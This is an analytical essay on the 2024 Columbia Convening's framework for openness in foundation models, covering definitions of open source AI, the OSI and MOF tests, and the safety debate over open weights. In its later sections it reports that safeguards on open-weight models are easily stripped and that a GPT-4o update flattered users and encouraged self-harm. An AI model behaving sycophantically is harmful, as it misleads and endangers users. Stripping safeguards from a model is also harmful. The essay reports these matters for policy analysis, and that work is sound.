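# The 2024 Columbia Convening on Openness and AI and its framework for openness in foundation models

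## The convening and the problem of defining open AI

The Columbia Convening on Openness and AI was a one-day workshop on what "open" should mean in artificial intelligence. Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics hosted it on 29 February 2024, and over 40 researchers, company staff and campaigners attended. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) presented the resulting framework that May, dividing an AI system into the parts that a developer can release or withhold.

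The framework centres on datasets, code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which together make up the model stack. The system stack adds the product that a company builds on the model, such as a chat interface, and the infrastructure the model runs on, such as chips and their drivers. Documentation, licensing and safeguards (measures against harmful use or failure) are attributes that apply to all of these parts. A developer can open each part to a greater or lesser degree. Readers can use the framework to describe what is open and how far, but Basdevant and colleagues chose not to list what a system must release to be called open, partly for technical reasons and probably partly because of who attended the convening.

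### What plays the part of source code

In ordinary software, a programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into the program that a computer runs. Anyone with the source code can read what the program does, change a line and compile it again. Richard Stallman's free software movement based four freedoms on this arrangement: to use a program for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, changed or unchanged. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the standard definition of open source software and approves the licences that meet it. Marda (2024) observed in *Technical Readout*, a summary of the workshop, that nobody confuses the source code with the compiler, the finished program or the licence.

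A foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, is built differently from ordinary software. Code sets the model's architecture and training procedure. Training then adjusts the model's weights until it predicts a very large body of data well, often snapshots of the web. Further rounds use smaller datasets, such as people's rankings of the model's answers. The finished model's behavior depends on the weights, which nobody can read the way they would read a program. The term "source code" is also ambiguous for these models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper by Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes the code that trains a model from the code that runs it, and a developer can publish either without the other.

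The training data is one candidate for the source. If training resembles compiling, then the weights correspond to the compiled program, and the data and training code correspond to what the programmer wrote. The way faults are repaired supports this reading. Basdevant and colleagues see no trivial way to remove information from the weights without retraining the whole system, so if some of the data turns out to be fraudulent, or the people it concerns withdraw their consent, the repair has to start from the data.

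The rival candidate is the weights. People who want to change a model seldom retrain it from scratch, which would cost far too much. Instead, they fine-tune it by continuing to train the existing weights on a modest number of new examples, which doesn't require the original data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues similarly in the questions and answers accompanying *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data matters for studying a model but is not necessarily what practitioners work on when they modify one. Basdevant and colleagues record both views in an appendix and do not choose between them.

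The comparison with compiling has another weakness. A compiler given the same source should produce the same program, but the result of training also depends on settings such as the learning rate and random seed, and on the exact versions of the underlying software, including the libraries that drive the graphics chips. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore concludes that weights, training code or a dataset alone will not let an outsider reconstruct the model. An outsider with all of them would still need the hardware, which is very expensive for a large model.

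It seems, then, that having some of the four freedoms no longer means having all of them. A person can use, fine-tune and share a model that has downloadable weights and a permissive licence. Studying it properly also requires the data and documentation, and rebuilding it requires nearly everything used to make it.

This is why the field distinguishes open-weight models from open source AI. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer releases. Open source AI is released on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it, but people disagree about what a developer must release to make that possible. For example, anyone who accepted Meta's terms could obtain the weights of Llama 2, but the licence restricted some uses, and in July 2023 the OSI declared that it was not an open source licence. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness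 in AI* (2026), there is still no single agreed definition.

### The dispute over releasing models

The convening grew out of a campaign for openness in AI. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) recounts that Camille François of Columbia and Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla drafted an open letter in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, gathered 1,821 signatures. It acknowledged that malicious people can abuse openly available models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the belief that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The signatories had not yet agreed on what openness meant, and they acknowledged different views on how developers should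 manage and release open source AI.

Other researchers wanted limits on release. Basdevant and colleagues cite *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* as an example of the case for restricting access to the most capable models, and they present their own work as a way to make that argument more precise. Meanwhile, the European Union's AI Act was nearing implementation, and in February 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments on powerful models with widely available weights.

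The workshop was closely linked to that consultation. On 25 March Mozilla (2024) publicised a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urging the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models. Mozilla also announced that its longer submission to the consultation would draw on the convening's findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Hugging Face and Meta referred to the convening in their submissions too. Several of the framework's sponsors were therefore already using it in a policy dispute, which is useful context for readers but no reason to dismiss it.

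### Who took part, and where they disagreed

A small group wrote a background document, which participants received before the event. In the interview *A Fireside Chat*, Tiwari, Mozilla's director of global product policy, describes the document as laying out a spectrum of openness. At the workshop, participants then went through the parts of an AI system and asked what opening each would achieve.

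Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024), first published on 6 March, lists 44 participants. They include Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist), an IBM executive, two people from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and two from EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains and releases open models. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's director, attended, as did staff from the Linux Foundation, the Allen Institute for AI and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. Eleven of the 44 had a Mozilla affiliation. Nobody on the list came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI.

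Some participants favoured staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and watches for harm. Others thought that opening parts other than the model mattered more, and a third group wanted every part of a system to be as open as possible. Some valued openness for its own sake, while others saw it as a means to ends such as competition or finding privacy harms. Tiwari was surprised by how much the participants agreed, but says they were divided over whether a developer must publish its training data or only a list of what the data contains. An appendix to the paper lists other unsettled questions, including whether only OSI-approved licences should be called "open source" and which components a developer must share to make a model reproducible.

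At least 19 of the 44 participants had signed the October letter, whose message was that openness is good for safety, so their agreement on the value of openness largely predated the workshop. The companies whose strongest models were closed had no one present to contest it. This does not make the claim wrong, but the paper is not evidence that the wider field accepts it.

Other points of agreement matter more because participants with different interests shared them. One, listed in the paper, is that open weights do not necessarily amount to open source. LeCun is one of the paper's sixteen authors, and so is Maffulli, whose organisation had publicly said less than a year earlier that Meta's licence was not open source. A framework without a threshold was perhaps the only kind that both could endorse. Not all the participants endorsed the text. By its own description, the paper reflects many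 of their insights, and 28 of the 44 are not among its authors.

Mozilla published two short readouts of the convening on 27 March 2024. One was Marda's technical summary. The other, Tiwari's *Policy Readout* (2024), set out the benefits and drawbacks of opening each component and made recommendations to governments. The full paper followed on 21 May, in the week of the AI Seoul Summit, as Mozilla's *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence* notes. The March diagram sorted everything into artifacts, documentation and distribution. The May paper added the system stack and turned safeguards, licensing and documentation into attributes that can attach to any component.

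### Gradient, score and binary

Many people had tried to define open AI before the convening. Basdevant and colleagues sort these attempts by whether they place a system on a gradient, give it a score, or classify it as open or not open.

Their main example of a gradient is the work of Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a policy researcher at Hugging Face who also attended the workshop. She distinguishes six levels of access:

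| Level | What outsiders can do | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or see selected outputs | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Gain access in steps over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Enter prompts on the developer's own service | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send queries from their own programs, sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
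| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves, with some components withheld | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain every component, including training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Systems nearer the open end are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their developers find misuse harder to control. The distinction between the last two levels matters most here because most of what the press calls open source AI is only downloadable. A single gradient doesn't capture everything about a release, though. Staged release is a schedule more than a fixed position, and GPT-2 has since moved along the gradient. Solaiman also noted that a downloadable model may be too large for most people to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) develops this point by separating the release of a component from practical access to it, which depends on computing resources, technical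 skill and how useful the component is to the recipient.

The paper's best-known example of a score is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 32 concern the resources that went into a model, 33 the model itself and 35 its distribution and use. Among the ten developers scored, Meta came top with 54 out of 100 and Amazon came last with 12. The average was 37.

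But these scores measure what a company discloses, and a company can disclose a good deal about a closed model. OpenAI, with the closed GPT-4, scored one point higher than Stability AI, which had released the weights of its image generator. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which used revised indicators, shows the gap more clearly. The average score was about 41. Three leading developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. Such scores are a poor proxy for openness. The paper's other example in this family, a Radboud University project that rates chatbot models on 13 criteria such as whether the training data is available, fits the description better.

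The OSI is the leading advocate of binary definitions. In Open Source Initiative's *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available*, Maffulli says the organisation champions the view that a system either meets a set of criteria or does not. The argument is practical, since a developer who wants to build on someone else's model needs to know whether she has the four freedoms, and partial permission is of little use to her. OpenForum Europe adds in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that treating openness as a gradient would undermine the test. The drawback is that a yes-or-no answer puts a model released with everything but its data in the same class as one that nobody outside the company has seen.

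Basdevant and colleagues classify the Model Openness Framework (MOF) as "binary", which is doubtful because this Linux Foundation scheme ranks models in three classes by which components are released under open licences. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) offer a defence in *The Model Openness Framework*, where they treat openness as a yes-or-no question about each component's licence and use the classes to rank completeness, meaning how many of the components a developer has released. They warn readers against taking the classes for a gradient of openness. Even so, their top class accepts training datasets under any licence or none, so the rule on licences is not quite as strict as they suggest.

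The classification is defensible on their terms, but only for half of the scheme. The paper also lists Pythia, LLM360 and OLMo as binary approaches, but these fit less well because they are projects that released models with nearly all their components, rather than definitions.

A harder problem is that the works sorted in this way measure different things. Solaiman places BLOOM, a language model that over a thousand volunteer researchers built in public, at the fully open end because its makers released all the components. White and colleagues say it is not open because its licence forbids certain uses. Expressing both answers as scores would not reduce the disagreement, because Solaiman is assessing access to the model while White and colleagues are assessing permission to use it.

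The convening's framework allows each component to be more or less open. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026), written for the later journal version, describes the framework as treating openness as a gradient rather than a binary. Maffulli could still sign the convening's paper because it leaves room for others to layer a yes-or-no test over its description. The paper presents the MOF and the OSI's draft definition as two such layers. The OSI released version 1.0 of its definition in October 2024.

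## Components and degrees of openness

### The model stack

Basdevant and colleagues start with the model, then cover what surrounds it. They split its datasets, code and weights into smaller parts because a developer who promises "open data" could mean any of several datasets, each with different uses.

Pre-training datasets are the very large collections used in the first round of training. Supervised fine-tuning datasets contain examples of a particular task, such as dialogue. Preference datasets record which answers people liked better, and developers use them to shape a model's style and teach it what to refuse. Developers then use evaluation datasets to test the trained model. An appendix adds the exact evaluation prompts, since even spacing and punctuation can change a model's score.

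The code includes scripts that filter and deduplicate the data, code for training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and the inference code that runs the finished model. It also includes the model's architecture and supporting libraries. Weights come in several versions. Base weights are the result of pre-training, and intermediate checkpoints are copies the developer saved during it. Adapted weights have had further training for a task such as chat, and compressed weights are smaller so that they can run on cheaper hardware. Few models have all of these parts, so a missing part has not necessarily been withheld. For example, a model with no chat training may have no preference data.

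The appendix explains what outsiders could do with each part. Some examples:

| Component | What opening it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Look for bias and hate speech in the text the model learned from |
| Preference data | See which answers the developer rewarded, and how it approached content moderation |
| Training code | Retrain the model on other data, or test how training choices affect what it memorises |
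| Base weights | Adapt the model to a new task or language, and examine its internal workings |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Study how the model changes during training |

These statements mostly describe what openness can make possible, with few cases of anyone doing it. Work on the Olmo models, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases with their data and code, has since provided two cases that would not have been possible with the final weights alone. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had traced unwanted behavior to individual examples in Ai2's preference training and tested targeted fixes. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorized or forgot it.

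### The product, the infrastructure and the attributes

People rarely use a model on its own. A company building a chatbot adds an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany each user's message), output settings and telemetry (records of how people use the product). Basdevant and colleagues place these in a product layer above the model. They place the infrastructure (chips, storage, drivers, compilers and machine-learning libraries) below the model. They take the distinction between a model and a system from the EU's AI Act, which treats a model as one component of an AI system.

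The distinction matters because a company can build a closed product on an open model. The product's users may then be unable to find out what is in the system prompt or what the company logs, even though anyone can download the model's weights.

The three attributes apply to all of these layers. Documentation includes the origin of a dataset, the instructions to the people who labelled it, and the model card, a short account of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. Licensing has to be checked part by part, because the data, code and weights may each have different terms or none. The paper cites research that found over 70% of popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face had no specified licence. Safeguards include usage policies, channels for reporting harm, safety training and filters on a model's inputs or outputs.

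The classification of safeguards changed the most between the March readout and the May paper. In March, Marda had listed guardrails as a kind of artifact and put usage policies and the type of release under "distribution". The May paper grouped all three together, on the grounds that treating safeguards as part of the model would be misleading, since safety depends on the whole system and its setting. It also added hardware and firmware, as participants had suggested.

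The new arrangement is better, but its categories overlap. System prompts appear in both the product layer and the safeguards, and weights with safety training appear under both weights and safeguards, so a score based on the framework would count them twice. A larger problem is that the safeguards heading covers both measures that make a system more open, such as publishing a content filter, and measures that make it less open, such as admitting only vetted researchers. A reader therefore has to ask separately whether a safeguard is open to inspection and whether it restricts access to something else.

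### Degrees and dependencies

A developer deciding how far to open a training dataset could publish nothing, a description, a sample, the full data for approved researchers, or the full data for everyone. Marda reproduced a draft diagram that set out levels like these for each part of the stack and drew "paths" between the levels that have to go together. For example, reproducing a research result might require certain levels of openness for code, data and weights all at once, and a developer who opened only two of the three would lose most of that benefit.

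Ai2's newest models in the Olmo family illustrate this. *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, describes five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which Ai2 released with training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. A researcher who has a checkpoint and the code can resume training from that point. If she also has the data, she can change one part of the training and compare the outcome with the original run. Repeating the training also takes suitable hardware. Pre-training the smallest model took about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia chips, and the largest took about a week on sixteen such machines. A university could repeat the smallest run fairly easily, but many would struggle with the largest.

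The May paper kept the idea that some benefits need several components together, but it defined no common scale of levels. It also doesn't provide the guide participants had wanted, which would turn a developer's goals into recommendations about what to open. The paper lists fifteen possible benefits, from cheaper public procurement to competition, separately from the components, although the appendix connects the two in places.

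The framework has no scale for the openness of individual components, although the paper summarises one that the Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF proposed in October 2023 for training data, models and code. Without a scale, two people can use the framework to describe the same release differently. If a developer publishes one paragraph about its training data, one person might record the data documentation as released and the other as withheld, and the framework has no rule for deciding between them. Releases are also harder to compare, and a legislator who wants to attach duties or exemptions to a given degree of openness has to define the degrees.

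There is a case for leaving the scale out, however. If one developer lets anyone download its training data without explaining it, and another thoroughly documents where its data came from without releasing it, the first is more helpful for retraining the model, but the second may be more helpful for checking whether the data was used with consent. Any single ranking of the two would hide a choice about what openness is for. That is a good reason not to use one scale for the whole system, but a weaker reason not to define levels for each component and note what each level permits. The March diagram was closer to having such component levels than the final paper was.

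### The Model Openness Framework as a test

A normative framework adds the missing thresholds. Basdevant and colleagues demonstrate this by laying the 17 items of the Model Openness Framework (MOF) over their own components. In the MOF, a release earns a class only if it includes every component on that class's list under a suitable licence:

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card and data card |
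| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus code for training, inference and evaluation, and the evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, data preprocessing code and intermediate checkpoints |

White and colleagues want each licence to suit the material it covers. They regard weights as data and would prefer developers to release them under an open data licence, but they accept the software licences that most developers use. Developers classify their own models by listing what they are releasing, checking each licence, recording the result in a machine-readable file and claiming a badge, which other people can dispute. This process requires few resources, so many models can be classified, but the label's reliability depends on developers being honest and other people checking their claims.

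The MOF also covers less than the convening's framework. It includes nearly all of the model stack and its documentation, but little else. White and colleagues exclude safety and the components that serve a model to users, so a Class I badge doesn't show whether the product has a public system prompt or any working filters.

### The Open Source AI Definition and its data rule

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) classifies a whole system as either open source or not. Basdevant and colleagues report that draft 0.0.8, from April 2024, set licensing conditions for eleven of the MOF's components. Training data was the difficult part. By August, according to Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024), the draft required enough information for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data", but not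 the data itself.

Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* notes that version 1.0, of 28 October 2024, requires the complete source code for training and running the system, but still only detailed information about the training data. In the final text, this means a full description of all the data, including any the developer cannot share, and a list of where to find or buy the rest. The weights must also be available on OSI-approved terms.

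The OSAID's requirements don't match the MOF's classes. The OSAID requires the code that processed the training data, while the MOF requires that code only for Class I. But the OSAID doesn't require evaluation data, which Class II does. A model could therefore meet either the OSAID or Class II without meeting the other.

The Open Source Initiative defends its data rule by arguing that open source requires sharing a program in the form people prefer to work on when they change it, and that for a trained model this form need not include the training data. There is also a practical reason for the rule, since a hospital may be able to train a model on patient records but not publish them, and much web text is under copyright. If releasing all the data were required, hardly any models trained on such data could qualify, however helpful their developers were.

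Critics answered that this leaves out the freedom to study. One contributor to the OSI's forum, in *[bug] OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study*, asked how a definition could promise that freedom while allowing data that nobody outside can see. Another, in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, responded to the OSI's claim that outsiders would have the same information as the original developers by arguing that this information is the data itself. A year later, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, two prominent figures in open source software, were still unconvinced. It listed the lack of an open-data requirement among the main complaints, along with doubts about whether the term "open source" could apply to AI at all.

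The critics seem to have the better argument about the freedom to study a model, and an example from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) supports them. The OSI says researchers could observe how Olmo memorises information only because Olmo is open source AI. But those researchers used the full training dataset and checkpoints, and a model could meet the OSI's definition with only a description of its data, which would make the same study impossible. The OSI has a stronger case on modification, because fine-tuning starts from the weights. The disagreement is partly about which of the four freedoms should be limited when developers cannot share the data.

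The data rule also makes this yes-or-no test less clear-cut than it looks. A description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system, which is a matter of degree, and nobody is likely to spend the money to test this for a large model. The OSI has also summarised the rule in different ways. In its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, it describes the rule as requiring the full data, or detailed information where the developer can't share it. In its September 2026 article, the requirement is "either the training data or a detailed account of how the data was built", which sounds more like a free choice.

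The OSI has treated the matter as unfinished from the start. It held a workshop with 20 experts on 10 and 11 October 2024, less than three weeks before it released version 1.0. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Data and Open Source AI* calls data governance "an unresolved issue". A year later, a conference session on the definition, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1*, was due to report on recommendations to the OSI's board for an updated version. The first of a series of meetings on the definition's future took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October 2026. Its aim, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon*, was to examine the definition's impact and shape its practical use. When the OSI published its account, *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), on 10 November, version 1.0 was still the current text. Governments have also started to develop their own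 vocabulary. According to *Open source in the AI age*, a post on a European forum for open source law, G7 digital ministers approved a "shared language" for AI openness in May 2026, to which the OSI contributed.

### Olmo and gpt-oss-120b compared

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a useful contrast to Ai2's models because its licence is as permissive as theirs. Olmo 3.1 32B, from December 2025, is a closer match for it than Olmicro, Ai2's newest Olmo release, because Olmicro consists only of base models, while gpt-oss-120b has had extensive training for reasoning and chat. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* presents Olmo 3.1 32B as part of a release of the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset that went into the model.

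| Component or test | Olmicro | Olmo 3.1 32B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Released | Released | Withheld, with a few sentences of description |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Not applicable | Released | Withheld |
| Training code | Released | Released | Withheld |
| Inference code and architecture | Released | Released | Released |
| Base weights | Released | Released | Withheld |
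| Intermediate checkpoints | 1,707 released | Released | Withheld |
| Adapted weights | Not applicable | Released | Released in compressed form |
| Main documentation | Technical report and evaluation results | Technical report and evaluation results | Model card with evaluation results, but no data card |
| MOF class | Probably I | I | None |
| OSAID 1.0 | Probably passes | Passes | Fails |

The MOF classes here apply White and colleagues' criteria and are not official ratings. The OSAID results for particular versions are also unofficial. For Olmicro, both are based on the assumption that Ai2 chose licences like those for Olmo 3.1, whose weights are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In one article, the OSI calls Olmo open source AI without naming a version. It doesn't rule on gpt-oss-120b there, but says that open-weight models in general fall short.

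Under the MOF, gpt-oss-120b falls short of Class III because OpenAI disclosed too little about its training data. OpenAI released the weights under Apache 2.0, so anyone can use, adapt and sell the model, and it published inference code and detailed test results. But Class III also requires a data card with key facts about the dataset, including how the developer collected it. OpenAI disclosed little more than that the data was text, ran to trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), emphasised science and coding, and had been filtered for hazardous material. A lenient assessor might accept this and award Class III. The model more clearly fails the OSAID, because OpenAI also withheld the training code.

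The convening's framework describes this release more fairly than either test. It shows that the model is very open to use and adaptation but nearly closed to study of how it was made. It also shows similarities between the two developers. Both mainly released models rather than products, so whoever builds a service on them chooses the system prompt, telemetry and outside filters. Both also trained on Nvidia chips, which depend on a good deal of proprietary software.

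OpenAI's pattern is the usual one among prominent releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, examined sixteen "notable open releases" and found that none came with the data recipe required by the OSI's definition. This isn't true of every open model. In the introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code, and the OSI said in the same month that Olmo qualified. Either such models were not among the sixteen, or Mozilla applied the data rule more strictly than the OSI does. Mozilla's comparison key also lists the ten criteria of the older definition for open source software, none of which mentions training data. The count is good evidence that well-known developers withhold their data recipes, but it doesn't measure how many models pass or fail the OSAID.

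## The argument about safety and benefits

Basdevant and colleagues make an implicit case for openness in their paper. Openness serves many separate ends, so an objection on one ground isn't enough to reject it. Safety depends on how and where people use a model, so nobody can judge it from the model alone. People who build systems on open models can add their own safeguards. The relevant risk is marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. These premises favour weighing release component by component and using a range of governance tools, instead of relying on limits to release.

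Each premise is at least partly right. The argument is weakest on safeguards, because people who download a model's weights can choose not to use any.

### Benefits and drawbacks

The paper's fifteen benefits, which it doesn't rank, fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Benefits |
|---|---|
| Research | Reproducible research; shared knowledge and education; building blocks that others can extend; unexpected discoveries; research on bias and environmental effects; more efficient training and use |
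| Accountability | Audits and explanations; tools for regulators and independent researchers; recourse against harmful decisions |
| Competition | A wider community of developers; models trained on more varied sources; cheaper procurement; less dependence on one supplier; room for new entrants |
| Security | Wide scrutiny that finds bugs and security flaws |

People who worry about open weights accept many of these benefits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that open weights let people with far less money adapt them to minority languages or to jobs such as medical note-taking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needs open weights for some of its own safety research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains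 that an organisation can also run an open model privately, and that no provider can then change or withdraw it.

Releasing weights doesn't deliver all fifteen benefits, however. For example, the paper claims that closed systems leave people no recourse against wrong decisions. But someone whose loan application is rejected needs an explanation and a way to appeal. She can't get these by downloading the bank's model, and the law can require the bank to provide them even if its model is closed.

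Other benefits depend on practical help. In a 2026 survey of developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of tools. Because Mozilla has an interest in promoting open models, its finding that they reach production less often is easier to believe.

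Basdevant and colleagues wrote much less about costs, even in their appendix on the components. Most of the tradeoff is in the earlier policy readout by Tiwari (2024):

| Component | Benefits of opening it | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Outsiders can reproduce and audit the work; running models gets cheaper | May expose trade secrets; people may misuse the tools |
| Datasets | Outsiders can look for bias and see how a developer specialised the model | May breach privacy; may spread harmful content |
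| Weights | Others can build on the model, adapt it to their language and culture, test it and study its inner workings | Someone may alter the weights maliciously or exploit the model |
| Documentation | Easier to compare models and foresee misuse | May reveal sensitive information; may create false trust in a system's safety |
| Distribution (licence, type of release, usage policy) | Clearer legal position; scrutiny in stages; channels for redress | Legal and ethical consequences of wide access; strict terms may deter safety research |
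| Guardrails | Outsiders can test and improve safety measures and audit content moderation | Detailed knowledge may help people get round them |

Tiwari didn't estimate how likely or serious these drawbacks are, so a leaked trade secret and a major cyberattack look much alike in the table. The row on weights also omits the most distinctive problem, that nobody can recall weights once they are released.

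Considering each component separately still helps with some decisions. A developer with privacy concerns can release weights but withhold data, and one that fears misuse can withhold weights but publish documentation and test results. This approach helps less in deciding whether to release the weights themselves, because the freedom to modify a model lets both a minority-language broadcaster and a criminal adapt it to their own purposes.

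### Safety in context

The claim that nobody can judge safety from the model alone comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They argue that safety depends largely on the context in which people deploy a model. For instance, a model asked to write a persuasive email from a bank has no way to determine whether the user works for the bank or wants to defraud its customers.

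The harm from accidental errors also depends on where a tool is used. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a second Columbia convening, discusses speech-to-text tools that inserted racial commentary and imaginary treatments into patients' medical records. Such errors would be embarrassing in a podcast transcript, but in a hospital they could lead a doctor to give the wrong care.

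This is a good reason not to call a model safe just because it passed some tests, but the model's own properties still matter. A model that can't find software flaws won't do so in any system that uses it, while a model with that ability may find them in many. François and colleagues themselves call the underlying safety of the base model "crucial". Basdevant and colleagues also accept that some content, such as fake intimate images of people who haven't consented, is inherently risky.

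Safeguards in the surrounding system have advantages for a company that wants a safe product. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model can add a content filter, inspect how the filter works and adjust it for its own users. François and colleagues add that controlling the whole system protects a developer from unexpected changes to the model. But closed models often come with some filters already in place, while developers who use open models have to assemble their own from tools that often duplicate each other and don't work together.

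The main objection is that one company's safeguards don't bind anyone else. If a hospital runs an open model behind careful filters, a fraudster can still run the same model without them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can usefully publish filters alongside their weights, but users can easily switch these off. In an appendix, Basdevant and colleagues concede that a malicious person can also undo a model's safety training once its weights are public.

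The developer of an open-weight model can't correct a mistake by recalling the model either. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting platforms can remove a harmful model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but determined users can find other copies.

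The framework is therefore right to treat safeguards as a property of the whole system. But with open weights, every user, including those who might harm others, chooses that system and its safeguards.

### Structured access and marginal risk

In a 2023 paper, Seger and colleagues argued for limits on releasing some highly capable models and said developers could pursue many of the goals of open release in other ways. One is structured access, which lets people use or study a model under the developer's limits without getting the weights. Basdevant and colleagues describe a version in which the developer first restricts access and watches for harm, then can release the weights once the model has passed its checks. Vetted researchers may get deeper access during the restricted stage.

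A developer that controls access to its model can ban abusive users, fix faults and withdraw the model. It can also decide who may study the model, which creates a conflict of interest when the research might embarrass it. Companies sometimes retire old models, and nobody can then repeat the experiments run on them.

Defenders of open models reply that critics often compare an open model with no model at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a better comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Basdevant and colleagues summarise in six steps:

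1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Analyse the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence or analysis of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

To assess the risk of scam emails, an analyst would first ask how much fraud criminals already commit with templates and closed chatbots, and how much of it spam filters and bank checks stop. She would then ask whether an open model would make more scams succeed, and whether the filters could adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues examined existing work on the risks of open models and found that the evidence was often lacking.

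This is a fair criticism of confident claims about danger, but missing evidence doesn't show that a risk is small. The lack of evidence is also a particular problem when nobody can reverse the decision to release a model, since some of the best evidence will only arrive afterward.

The choice of baseline is another difficulty, because each developer can compare its model with the latest release and conclude that it adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a substantial one. If ten successive releases each raised a risk by 5%, it would rise by about 63% in total. An analyst can detect the cumulative increase by also measuring from a fixed earlier date, but the six steps don't require this.

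The other reply is to place controls further downstream. In a December 2023 policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues encouraged governments to look for "choke points", such as banks' checks on unusual payments, where they could stop harm more effectively than by limiting models. Tiwari recommended mandatory risk assessments for certain applications, independent audits, stronger privacy law and liability rules that distinguish among the people who develop and deploy a system.

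Most of these tools would be worthwhile whether models were open or closed. But audits and liability work best on organisations that a regulator can identify, so they do little about someone who runs a downloaded model in private. The remaining controls on that person are those run by potential targets, such as banks and software companies. Whether these controls are enough depends on the type of harm.

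### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Bengio and colleagues published a report in February 2026, with Seger, Kapoor and Bommasani all in its writing group. They accept that open-weight models have research and economic benefits, and also that their safeguards are easier to remove and their use is harder to monitor, but they don't recommend any policy.

The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Open weights do seem to add risk here, because a company that runs a closed image generator can block such requests and ban the people who make them. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of text models modified to disable safeguards, but that count doesn't measure how much harm people have done with them.

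For the most serious harms from text models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, researchers mostly measure what a model can do. Some modify the model as an attacker might and then test it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for such worst-case tests of open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before release, and the altered versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. This is evidence of low marginal risk for one model, although it comes from the developer.

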